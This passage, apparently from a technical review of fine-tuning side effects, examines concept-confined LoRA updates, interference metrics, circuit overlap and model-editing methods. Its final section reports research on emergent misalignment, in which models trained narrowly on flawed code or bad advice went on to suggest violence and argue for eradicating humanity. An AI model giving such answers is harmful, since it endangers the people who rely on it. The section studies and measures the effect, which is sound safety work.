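Strict confinement lowered retention on the aircraft task to 43.8%, compared with 53.1% without confinement. The confine term and the anchor term each recovered about half of what LoRA had lost on that task, and together they recovered three-quarters. These gains did not reduce accuracy on the new tasks.

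Measurements inside the model also show that confined updates leak. With the confine term alone, the adapter wrote less along the directions of the retention concepts, but the activations of those concepts still drifted. The anchor term directly reduced this drift, as well as drift in the task concepts, which it did not target.

It is less clear why hard projection was so harmful. In theory, the confine term becomes a hard projection as λ_conf grows without limit. At the highest λ_conf that Kowsar and colleagues tried, almost none of the update lay outside the region, yet retention with the anchor term was 70.9%, compared with 63.8% for hard projection with the same anchor. The two updates changed nearly the same region, so their location cannot explain the difference. How the adapter reached its final weights during training probably matters too.

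Kowsar and colleagues also enlarged the region by raising the number of task concepts from 32 to 512, with both terms in use. Accuracy hardly changed, but retention fell by 8.1 points on aircraft and 5.0 on birds. Some of this drop is expected from the overlap argument, because a larger subspace contains a larger part of every other concept's read-out vector. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has about a quarter of its length inside a 256-dimensional region, while its typical overlap with a single direction is 0.016. However, enlarging the task set also removes concepts from the pool available to the anchor, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of region size.

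Drift in the retention concepts appears to cause part of the forgetting. Removing these 128 concepts from the original CLIP model lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from 86.0% to 80.5%, while scaling 128 randomly chosen active concepts changed it by at most 0.2 points. But LoRA fine-tuning lowered the same average by 12.3 points over the ten tasks, so changes to other concepts probably contributed too.

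#### Does it matter which concepts the anchor protects?

The choice of concepts the anchor protects matters somewhat on the image tasks. The table shows CIFAR-100 retention for different choices, with the confine term kept in place.

| Concepts under the anchor | Aircraft | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| The 128 most active | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| 128 at random | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| The 128 least active | 64.8 | 67.9 |
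| All active concepts | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| All active concepts, weighted by activation | 73.0 | 74.1 |

Protecting every active concept equally worked less well than protecting 128 chosen at random. Giving more weight to the more active concepts made protecting all of them work at least as well as protecting the chosen set. The benefit therefore seems to come from concentrating the penalty on the most active concepts, and choosing a short list is only one way to do that. A short list has the advantage that people can inspect it.

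In the language test, the choice of concepts made almost no difference. Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA score fell from 61.5% to 27.6% with ordinary LoRA, but only to 43.5% with Concept-Guided Retention. When the anchor used random concepts instead, the score was 43.4%. Across three tests of general knowledge, the average was 22.6% with the chosen concepts and 22.1% with random ones, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs. These experiments did not test the confine term separately, so it may account for much of the improvement over ordinary LoRA.

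The damage was also less uniform than the TriviaQA result suggests. On NQ-Open, another of the three tests, the model scored 7.9% before fine-tuning, 11.1% after LoRA and 12.0% with Concept-Guided Retention. LoRA evidently did not erase general knowledge as a whole, and some of the changes in score may reflect how the model phrased its answers.

#### Costs and blind spots

Concept-Guided Retention raised average retention in all 60 combinations of the ten image tasks and six types of adapter. With ordinary LoRA, the average rose from 74.1% to 80.2%. Accuracy hardly dropped on most tasks, but LoRA's accuracy at reading house numbers fell from 89.4% to 85.8%, and the other five adapters lost 2.7 to 4.1 points on that task. Accuracy at judging the orientation of simple shapes also fell slightly. In the language test, the method raised the TriviaQA score of one adapter type, AdaptFormer, from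 38.1% to 59.4%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 5.0 to 4.4.

A poor SAE might explain some of these losses, but not all of them. The SAE accounted for only 23% of the variation in CLIP's activations on the simple shapes, compared with 87% on one dataset of everyday objects. But it accounted for similar shares on house numbers (67%) and aircraft (66%), and the aircraft task lost no accuracy with ordinary LoRA.

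An anchor based on an SAE also cannot protect what the SAE fails to represent. Prasanth K took the changes that LoRA adapters made to Gemma-2-9B's activations and passed them through the model's standard SAE. In every layer tested, the reconstruction error was larger than the change itself. This is a harsh test, because the SAE had learned to reconstruct whole activations rather than differences between them. Still, the result suggests that a drift penalty on existing SAE concepts could miss part of what an adapter does.

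Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) proposed SAILS in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. It uses an SAE only to set the starting value of the adapter's write matrix B, which training can then change freely. In the tests by Kowsar and colleagues, SAILS had an average retention of 72.7% on the image tasks, slightly below ordinary LoRA, and scored 32.0% on TriviaQA, slightly above LoRA. Starting in a concept's subspace was therefore not enough to limit leakage, though these tests do not show whether SAILS achieves its intended purpose of safety alignment.

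### Does superposition make leakage unavoidable?

*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (November 2026) argues that no choice of weights can isolate one capability. Chen, Zhu and Wang, who earlier favoured training only selected parts of a model, now attribute much of the damage from fine-tuning to interference between features in superposition.

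The theory begins with what happens when a model reads one feature from a stream that contains several. If the stream is a sum of feature directions f_j with strengths a_j, reading feature i gives

f_i·h = a_i + Σ a_j(f_i·f_j), summed over all j ≠ i

The sum is interference from the other features. Pretraining data are varied enough that any two features rarely occur together, so the model can pack them into nearly perpendicular directions.

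Fine-tuning on narrow data changes this because the same few features keep occurring together. If two features f_a and f_b always appear as a pair, the model can save space by merging them into one direction, halfway between the two. This costs almost nothing on the new task. On a general input that contains only f_a, however, the merged direction reconstructs

½(f_a + f_b)

The model now represents f_b at half strength even though f_b is absent from the input. Later layers pass this error on, and it changes the answer if it exceeds the correct token's lead over the other tokens.

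This step from narrow data to merged features is the least certain part of the account. It relies on earlier work with small artificial networks, in which features that occurred together merged when the network lacked room to represent them separately. A large model may not reorganise its features in the same way during brief fine-tuning.

#### What the impossibility claim requires

The claim that no set of weights is isolated depends on a separate argument. The theory describes each weight channel (a row or column of a matrix) as a mixture of features that serve the task and features that serve other purposes. It assumes that the other features have a total weight greater than zero, so any trained channel has some connection to them.

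This condition is weak. A channel that carries its target feature with a coefficient of 1 and an unrelated feature with a coefficient of 0.001 satisfies it, but training that channel might affect the unrelated feature only a thousandth as much as the target. The theory itself assumes that the channels chosen for a task connect mainly to that task's features, so tiny leakage would be consistent with it.

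If a model has more features than dimensions, at least two features must overlap, but one feature could still have a dimension to itself while the others share the rest. Superposition alone therefore does not force every concept to overlap with others. To rule out this exception, the theory also assumes that every channel is mixed. It uses an idealised model in which each feature has its own row of hypothetical weights, so that changes to weights translate directly into changes to features.

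The theory gives a stronger reason why an update cannot protect everything exactly. Some methods keep an update at right angles to every direction that other tasks use. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 independent protected directions fill the space, so only a zero update is at right angles to all of them. A developer can therefore protect some concepts exactly or many approximately, but cannot keep every read-out value unchanged. Because of thresholds, many of those values can change without any effect, so this limit also does not determine how much leakage will occur.

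#### A test of localised training

The same paper tested CLUE, a localised training method that freezes half of a model's weights before fine-tuning. The paper compared CLUE with full fine-tuning on 14 tasks in three models, mixing general examples into the training data for both. It measured general ability as average accuracy on 44 other benchmarks.

CLUE had the higher general accuracy in 38 of the 42 comparisons, but never by more than 2.3 points. For example, with Qwen2.5-7B trained on school mathematics, the scores were 66.9% and 66.8%. Many of the individual differences may be noise, but so many in the same direction suggest a small real benefit. The comparison did not include a random half of the weights, so we can't tell whether any benefit came from CLUE's choice of weights.

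Chen, Zhu and Wang also counted how often, on general text, the right token beat a competing token before fine-tuning but lost to it afterwards. Freezing half the weights did not reduce this count. The table gives the number of new losses in Qwen2.5-7B, in millions. AEGIS, the paper's own method, adds a penalty for changes in the right token's lead over each competitor.

| Training task | Full fine-tuning | CLUE | AEGIS |
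|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 5.700 | 5.747 | 4.309 |
| School mathematics | 2.321 | 2.322 | 1.546 |
| Writing code | 1.941 | 1.942 | 1.370 |

AEGIS reduced new losses by about a quarter to a third, which supports controlling what a model does on other inputs as well as which weights change. Some advantage was likely because AEGIS penalises almost the same quantity reported in the table. In the mathematics experiment, the gain was more modest: its general accuracy was 68.3%, 1.5 points higher than with full fine-tuning.

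The counts also need some caution. Before training on mathematics, the right token was losing 18.6 million comparisons. Full fine-tuning recovered 5.7 million of these and added new losses, which should leave about 15.1 million, but the paper reports 4.4 million. It counts only the top half of competing tokens, so if that half changed during training, the totals before and after would cover different comparisons.

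## How is interference between concepts measured, and what predicts it?

After a scoped update, a developer can look for interference in the model's answers, in the probabilities it assigns to answers, or in its internal activations. The results can differ, because a probability can change a lot without changing the answer, and an activation can change without affecting either.

### Answers to other questions

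The simplest test is accuracy on questions outside the target. These can be close to the target, such as questions about other physicists after an edit to Pierre Curie, or unrelated to it. If Acc_j(θ) is the share of questions about concept j that a model with weights θ answers correctly, then the effect on j of an update for concept i is

M(i, j) = Acc_j(θ_i) − Acc_j(θ_0)

Here θ_0 stands for the original weights and θ_i for the weights after the update. A negative value means harm.

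This difference shows only the net change. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and an update breaks 10 of those answers while correcting 10 others. Accuracy stays at 70%, so M is zero, although one in seven of the right answers has gone. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, use a score that catches such losses:

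locality = 1 − (right answers that the edit breaks ÷ right answers before the edit)

In the example, this gives 1 − 10/70, or 0.86. The measure does not count gains or changes from one wrong answer to another.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) use a similar count in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* to test whether facts edited into a model survive later fine-tuning. Their Edit Flip Ratio is the share of successful edits that fail afterwards. The overall success rate can hide these failures if other edits start to work. For example, they edited 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, a method for making many edits at once, and then fine-tuned the whole model on unrelated commonsense questions. The success rate rose from 77.9% to 81.2% because some edits that had failed began to work.

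### Probabilities and activations

A more sensitive measure compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token y after a text x. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over many texts:

D = average over x of Σ_y p_0(y | x) · log(p_0(y | x) ÷ p_i(y | x))

Here p_0 and p_i are the probabilities before and after the update. The measurement doesn't require a list of right answers, so a developer can run it on any text.

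A model's answer can stay the same when the divergence is large and change when it is small. Suppose the model can answer only "Paris" or "Rome" and chooses the more probable one. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 90% to 60%, the divergence is 0.23 and the model still answers "Paris". If it falls from 51% to 49%, the divergence is 0.0008, but the answer changes to "Rome". Averaging the divergence over many texts can also hide a severe change in a few of them.

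To see which concepts moved, a developer can measure the drift of labelled SAE features:

drift_k = average over x of |f_k(h_i(x)) − f_k(h_0(x))|

where f_k is the activation of feature k, and h_0(x) and h_i(x) are the residual stream before and after the update. Concept-Guided Retention uses a squared version of this as a training penalty, so low drift in a model trained that way is weak evidence that nothing else changed.

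Rare features need separate treatment. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand and its activation halves from 10 to 5, its average drift is 0.005. A common feature that moves by 0.1 on every token has 20 times the drift, though the change may matter much less. Averaging only over inputs that activated the feature before fine-tuning corrects for this, but it misses inputs where the feature newly appears. Gaps in the SAE and its labels also limit this measure.

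### A matrix of effects

With several concepts, the values of M(i, j) form a matrix. In this invented example, a developer trains three copies of a model, each on one concept, and tests all three copies on every concept. Each entry is the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Update for | French | Spanish | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | +20 | +9 | 0 |
| Spanish | −12 | +18 | −1 |
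| Arithmetic | +2 | +2 | +25 |

The diagonal shows how well each copy learned its own concept, and the other six entries show interference. Those six average zero, even though training on Spanish lowered the model's French score by 12 points. Averaging their absolute values gives 4.3, but this counts the 9 points that Spanish gained from French training as damage. Averaging the losses over all six entries, with gains set to zero, gives 2.2. Nearly all the harm is in one entry, which this average doesn't show, so a developer also needs to know the worst entry.

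The effect can also depend on which of the two concepts is trained. Here, training on French helps Spanish, but training on Spanish harms French. A measure that gives each pair of concepts a single number cannot show this difference.

The choice of average can change which editing method ranks higher. Zhu and colleagues scored methods for editing medical models on ten measures, including whether the edit worked, whether it extended to new cases and whether it left other answers intact. For the model LLaVA-Med, the plain average of the ten scores is 0.58 for LoRA and 0.52 for BalancEdit, which stores its edits separately from the model's ordinary weights. LoRA ranks higher even though it scored 0.03 on preserving correct answers to other questions about the same image. Zhu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score pulls down sharply, and which gives LoRA 0.21 and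 BalancEdit 0.46.

An average over the tested concepts misses damage to untested ones. In the experiment on destroying a model's German, the final edit left French and Spanish almost unchanged but damaged Italian. A matrix with columns only for French, Spanish and English would have shown almost no leakage. Measuring divergence on varied text reduces this problem, but only for subjects that the text covers.

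Measuring a full matrix also takes a lot of compute. For 100 concepts, a developer needs 100 training runs and 10,000 tests. A low-compute way to predict which concepts will interfere would therefore be useful.

### Do overlapping circuits interfere?

The overlap between the circuits that serve two concepts may predict how much the concepts interfere. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, tested this with patterns of logical reasoning in the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. One pattern is "if A or B, then C; C is false; what is B?" In some questions, A, B and C are meaningless strings of letters. In others, they are statements about real subjects, such as whether erosion shaped an area that has no steep mountains. The model must answer "true" or "false", or "N/A" when the premises do not settle the question.

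For each pattern, the researchers took ten questions and wrote a corrupted version of each by keeping the premises but asking about the first statement in them, so the model no longer had to reason to the conclusion. They scored every connection with edge attribution patching (EAP), averaged the scores over the ten questions and kept the top 5% as the pattern's circuit.

They then measured the distance between circuits in three ways. If w_i and w_j are a connection's scores for the two patterns, two of the distances are

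Jaccard distance = 1 − Σ min(w_i, w_j) ÷ Σ max(w_i, w_j)

edit distance = Σ |w_i − w_j| ÷ Σ max(w_i, w_j)

with sums over all the connections in either circuit. Suppose three connections score 4, 2 and 0 for one pattern and 1, 2 and 3 for the other. The smaller scores sum to 3 and the larger ones to 9, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. The differences sum to 6, so the edit distance is 6/9, which is also 0.67. The two will always match, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, because the larger of two numbers minus the smaller is their absolute difference. Agreement between these two distances, as published, is therefore not independent evidence.

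The third measure, optimal-transport distance, treats each circuit's scores as a pile of material and finds the least movement needed to rearrange one pile into the other. Moving material between similar connections counts as less movement, so circuits in neighbouring components can count as close even if they share no connections.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a few questions from one pattern and measured the absolute change in its accuracy on each of the others. They fitted a straight line:

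|Acc_j(θ_i) − Acc_j(θ_0)| ≈ α + β × distance(i, j)

The slope β was negative for all three distances, so patterns with closer circuits affected each other more. The correlations remained negative across different random seeds, subsets of the data and amounts of editing. The researchers state only the direction of the correlations in the text and show their sizes in plots.

Lei and colleagues call this the Circuit-Interference Law and, in their abstract, describe interference as proportional to overlap. Proportionality would mean that doubling the overlap doubles the interference and that circuits with no overlap do not interfere, but a negative correlation with distance does not establish either claim.

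The researchers used absolute changes, so the result also shows only the size of the effect, not whether it is harmful. Their distances are the same in both directions, so they cannot predict interference that differs by direction, as in the French and Spanish case. Patterns with similar circuits may also have similar wording or answers, and those similarities alone could cause interference.

### Reshaping circuits before an edit

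A stronger test is to change the overlap and see whether interference changes too. Lei and colleagues did this with a method they call REdit, which first trains the model to use more distinct circuits and then edits it with ordinary LoRA. For each pattern, REdit scales the list of connection scores to length one, giving a vector a. It compares a with a vector a⁺ from other questions of the same pattern and with vectors n from different patterns, and minimises

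L = −log [exp(a·a⁺) ÷ (exp(a·a⁺) + Σ exp(a·n))]

Training rewards similar circuits for the same pattern and dissimilar circuits for different patterns. A meta-learning step averages the results of several short training runs, which is meant to help the separation extend to patterns outside the training set.

Reshaping could itself damage the model, so REdit adds two protections. One penalises KL divergence from a recent copy of the model on questions the model already answers correctly. The other halves the component of each update along the gradient of the loss on the logic questions.

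The table compares the results with those of three editing methods that do no reshaping. One of them, AlphaEdit, restricts its edits to directions that existing knowledge barely uses. Each cell gives generality (accuracy on other questions of the edited pattern) and then locality, both in per cent. The unedited model answered only 45% to 61% of questions correctly, so the locality scores presumably cover only the questions it got right.

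| Difficulty | LoRA | ROME | AlphaEdit | REdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 63.8 / 84.9 | 67.8 / 89.8 | 67.9 / 87.0 | 74.1 / 94.3 |
| Level 2 | 58.4 / 91.5 | 61.3 / 93.1 | 58.8 / 93.3 | 64.8 / 94.3 |
| Level 3 | 50.1 / 92.3 | 51.5 / 94.6 | 54.2 / 92.2 | 55.0 / 94.4 |

REdit's advantage was large on the easiest questions and small on the hardest, where ROME preserved slightly more. After reshaping, circuits for different patterns were further apart and interfered less, and an edit had more effect on other questions with the same pattern. This supports the idea that overlap between circuits causes some interference.

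However, separating the circuits does not account for all of the gain. On the easiest questions, removing either protection lowered locality from 94.3% to about 90%, a loss of around half of REdit's advantage over LoRA. Reshaping also made the model slightly better at logic before any edit. The other editing methods had no such extra training, so part of the gain in generality may come from practice. REdit still improved both scores on patterns left out of the reshaping, so practice on the same patterns is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

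The method also helped outside the main experiment. On questions about dates, it raised LoRA's generality from 44.2% to 57.6% and its locality from 87.6% to 90.7%. In Gemma-3-1B, it raised locality from 76.3% to 80.6% on the easiest logic questions but only from 87.0% to 87.3% on the hardest. The method's stated aims include preserving factual knowledge, but the locality scores cover only other patterns in the same dataset.

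### Overlap between very different tasks

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that have less in common. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B) to judge sentiment, answer questions about a passage or translate English into French, with two datasets for each task.

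They first asked whether the layers that change most during training are also the most important. They measured change by comparing the attention patterns and the residual stream before and after training, and importance by EAP scores, using corrupted inputs that hid the sentiment words, the answer or the whole English sentence. Replacing the activations of the 400 highest-scoring connections reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

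The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers that changed most. The residual stream changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network. Shone and Dunlap found a similar mismatch in models with hidden behaviours. A developer who predicts interference from the layers that changed most could therefore miss the important connections.

Li and colleagues then trained each model on one dataset, tested it on datasets for the other two tasks and compared the change with the overlap between the tasks' top 400 connections. This gave 24 pairs of training and test datasets for each model. They report that damage tended to increase with overlap in all four models, with a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2 Small.

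The figures in their table do not support this for every model. The Pearson correlation calculated from those 24 pairs is about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.06 for GPT-2 Small and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, the largest change is an 87.8% drop in translation after training on question answering, and that pair has the smallest overlap of all, at 3.5%. This part of the table does not distinguish gains from losses, so if some of the changes were improvements, the correlations would be different.

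In Llama-3.2-1B, the training task predicts damage to other tasks much better than overlap does. The model's scores on the other tasks fell by an average of 81% after training on sentiment, but by only 11% after training on question answering or translation. The average overlap was nearly the same, at 29% and 28%. Training on the Yelp reviews cut the score on one translation dataset by 82.9%, whereas training on that dataset cut the Yelp score by only 5.8%. A likely reason is that sentiment training teaches the model to reply with a single label, which makes it useless for translation, while learning to translate does much less to stop it from choosing a label.

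To test whether the shared components cause the damage, the researchers froze them and trained the rest of the model. In all nine combinations they report, which cover only Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, the score on the second task was between 2.05% and 84.34% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Those percentages are relative to the damaged score, so they don't show how much of the loss the model recovered. For Qwen trained on sentiment and tested on translation, the gain was 78%. With one pair of datasets, ordinary fine-tuning had left 0.7% of the original score, which a 78% gain would raise to 1.2%. With another, it had left 61%, and the same gain would more than restore the original score. The researchers name only the types of task for this experiment, not the datasets, so either case is possible.

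They also do not report freezing an equal number of other components, or how well the partly frozen models learned the first task, so these models may have kept more only because they learned less. The result is consistent with shared components causing interference, but it doesn't show that freezing those components works better than freezing others.

### Why overlap sometimes helps

Similar overlaps can accompany a gain or a loss. In GPT-2 Small, training on Yelp reviews raised the score on SST-2, a set of film reviews, by 47%, with an overlap of 45%. It lowered the score on a translation dataset by 23%, with an overlap of 43%.

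A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let g_i and g_j be the gradients of the losses for two concepts. A small training step on concept i, with learning rate η, changes the loss on concept j by approximately

ΔL_j ≈ −η (g_i · g_j)

If g_i = (2, 1) and g_j = (1, 1), the dot product is 3 and the loss on j falls by 3η. If g_j = (−1, −1), the loss rises by 3η. Both concepts depend on the same two weights in either case, so a measure of overlap would not distinguish the two cases. The two review datasets pair much of the same language with the same label, so they are likely to push many shared weights in the same direction.

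Training on one task can also improve performance on another without much overlap between them. In Llama-2-7B, training on SST-2 raised the Yelp score by 89%, although the overlap was only 8%. Perhaps the model mainly learned to answer with the required labels.

These cases matter for Lei and colleagues' law because the law predicts absolute change, which does not distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones. A developer who wants to prevent damage needs to predict the direction of the change as well as its size.

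### Angles between gradients

The dot product g_i · g_j is zero when two gradients are perpendicular, so concepts with nearly perpendicular gradients might interfere little. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested how well the angle between tasks' gradient subspaces predicts forgetting when a model learns tasks one after another with LoRA. A task's subspace is the span of the gradients collected while training on it. The smallest principal angle, θ_min, is the smallest angle between any direction in one task's subspace and any direction in the other's, so it is zero if the subspaces share a single direction, even if they are otherwise perpendicular.

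Steele proposes the formula

forgetting = α(1 − cos²θ_min) + β

On synthetic tasks with controlled angles, the term in brackets correlated with forgetting at 0.994, and the fitted value of α was 1.93. The term is 0 when the subspaces share a direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. Because α is positive, the formula predicts the most forgetting when the subspaces are perpendicular, which is the opposite of what the gradient calculation suggests.

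Steele acknowledges this and suggests that more varied tasks were also harder to retain. That could be true of real tasks, but it is less convincing for synthetic ones built to isolate the angle. The mathematical argument doesn't settle the matter either, because it starts with a term proportional to cos θ_min, which shrinks as the angle grows, and replaces it with one that increases.

The evidence from real tasks is mixed. Steele trained ViT-Base, an image model, on ten groups of classes from CIFAR-100. Across pairs of groups, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, so wider angles went with less forgetting. A layer-by-layer analysis gave a correlation of 0.525, in the opposite direction, with six of seven layers agreeing. Steele had only eight to ten pairs of tasks, and estimates that a correlation of 0.5 from eight pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.2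 to 0.9.

Steele also compared ordinary LoRA with O-LoRA, a method designed to keep successive updates perpendicular. Forgetting was 13.5% with LoRA and 12.9% with O-LoRA, a difference that was not statistically significant. But O-LoRA barely changed the average angle, which was about 60 degrees with both methods, so the comparison cannot show whether a wider angle would reduce forgetting.

### Topics that lie close together

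The similarity of a model's internal representations may also predict interference. In models that answer questions about medical images, Zhu and colleagues found that the vectors representing different images and questions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

An adapter could easily respond to the wrong topic when two concepts have similar vectors. If the vectors for a brain scan and a heart scan have a similarity of 0.8, an adapter whose read side points along the brain vector will respond 80% as strongly to the heart scan as to the brain scan. To avoid this, the adapter must read from the part of each vector that distinguishes the two, which may be small.

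The researchers edited the 7-billion-parameter model HuatuoGPT-Vision on brain and lung questions only, then examined how it represented the brain, lung, abdomen and heart. LoRA shifted the average representation of all four topics. With BalancEdit, which applies a stored edit only when a new input is close enough to an edited one, almost all the movement was in the two edited topics.

Across the four medical models in the main benchmark, LoRA preserved only 3% to 11% of right answers to other questions about an edited image, while BalancEdit preserved 55% to 77%. However, BalancEdit's narrower corrections carried over less often to images that showed the edited condition together with others, in 22% to 31% of cases compared with 34% to 68% for LoRA.

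The crowding of topics helps explain why local edits are difficult, but both methods faced the same crowding, so it cannot by itself predict which edits will leak. The researchers plot how the four topics moved but do not measure whether the topics that moved furthest also lost the most answers.

### What a map of the original model cannot predict

Two updates can interfere even when they change none of the same weights. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers erased more edits than fine-tuning every layer. The edits depended on signals from those unedited layers.

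Later fine-tuning can undo an edit even if the edit was kept away from existing knowledge. After 100 edits to Llama-2-7B, LoRA fine-tuning reduced the success of AlphaEdit's edits from 93.3% to 58.0%, compared with a fall from 86.0% to 76.3% for MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training can overwrite the little-used directions where AlphaEdit places its edits because changing them barely affects the loss on the new task.

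Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that location matters more for side effects than for learning. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they edited 1,000 facts by fine-tuning one layer, or one part of a layer, at a time. The models could learn the facts at nearly every location. They kept more of their general ability, measured on mathematics, knowledge and translation, when a single MLP matrix was trained than when a whole layer was. The best layer varied between models, from layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B to layer 23 in Mistral-7B.

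The order of training had a large effect too. Yang and colleagues divided 1,000 facts into five equal groups and taught them to Llama-3-8B on two schedules. In one, the model learned each fact fully before moving on to the next. By the end, it gave the edited answer for only 51% of facts in the first group, compared with 96% in the last. In the other, the model trained on all the facts in repeated passes, and it gave the edited answer for 97% to 99% of facts in every group. Both schedules used the same facts and fine-tuning method, so a prediction based only on circuits in the original model would have been the same for both.

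## Can a small, narrow update change a model's general conduct?

Leakage can reach well beyond neighbouring facts and related skills. Fine-tuning on one narrow task sometimes makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

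Betley and colleagues measured the effect with eight open-ended questions, none of them about code. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions, fixed in advance.

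When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore could not explain the effect, and the intent implied by the examples seemed to matter.

### How well the effect replicates

Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B experiment and found 6.6% of coherent answers misaligned, which is consistent with the original 4.7%. Nadaf tested the smaller Qwen2.5-14B and found rates of 1.8% to 5.2% after training on flawed code, but 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version. Because the security-course version was the control, Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast that had defined the effect.

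The broadest replication is EMERGE, the benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with one training recipe, then tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test items on the subject of the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

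Δ = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour. Average shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on good answers to the same prompts produced almost no shift, so the effect came from the content of the answers. However, Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence.

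The original dataset, insecure code, was a weak cause of misalignment in these models. On Betley's eight questions, models trained on it had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, compared with 0.18 for models trained on incorrect financial advice. The insecure-code models still shifted by 0.18 in discrimination, which a developer using only the eight questions would have missed.

### A single write direction is enough

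A very small update can produce emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues and Soligo and colleagues showed this in 2025 with rank-one LoRA adapters on the MLP down-projection, the matrix through which an MLP writes into the residual stream. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B with one such adapter, trained on risky financial advice. In that model the matrix connects 13,824 neurons to a stream of 5,120 dimensions, so the adapter has 13,824 + 5,120 = 18,944 trainable numbers, little more than one for every million weights in the model.

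This update is extremely confined by the measures used for scoped updates, because it changes one matrix and adds a single write direction to it. But the adapter's read side isn't limited to the subject of the training data. If it responds to most text, and the write direction affects whether later layers produce careful or reckless answers, the update changes the model's conduct on nearly every subject.

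The rank-one results show that neither the number of trained weights nor the number of write directions indicates how far a behaviour will spread. An update scoped to a concept might not spread in the same way, because nobody placed these adapters to serve a named concept, and training could adjust the read and write directions to fit the harmful advice. A developer who fixes the write direction in advance could reject one that affects general conduct, if someone recognises it. An automatic search might not reject it. For example, Concept-Guided Retention permits the directions that most affect the loss on the new task, and a direction for recklessness could rank highly if the task data are reckless.

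Qwen3.8-27B showed almost no shift. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its architecture may explain this, because their adapters reached the attention projections in only 16 of its 64 layers. However, they also adapted the MLPs in every layer, and in the rank-one experiments on other models, adapting one MLP matrix was enough to cause a shift.

Some more detailed claims about these small adapters look less secure. Turner and colleagues reported that the adapter's direction turns sharply at the point in training when misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in their first phase of training but not in later ones, and it did not consistently track the model's behaviour. They also found at first that about 40 examples of good advice cured a misaligned model, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers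 matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

### Why would a narrow lesson spread?

One leading explanation is that a model already represents different kinds of speaker, or personas, because it learned to predict text by all of them. Training on reckless advice then strengthens a reckless persona, which the model uses on every subject.

Nadaf looked for this persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in the model's activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including code and medicine. These subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical. Random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008.

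Nadaf then removed the shared persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model's activations raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%, which supports the view that the subspace helps cause misalignment. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Either the trained model had other ways to express it, or the later removal was a weaker intervention.

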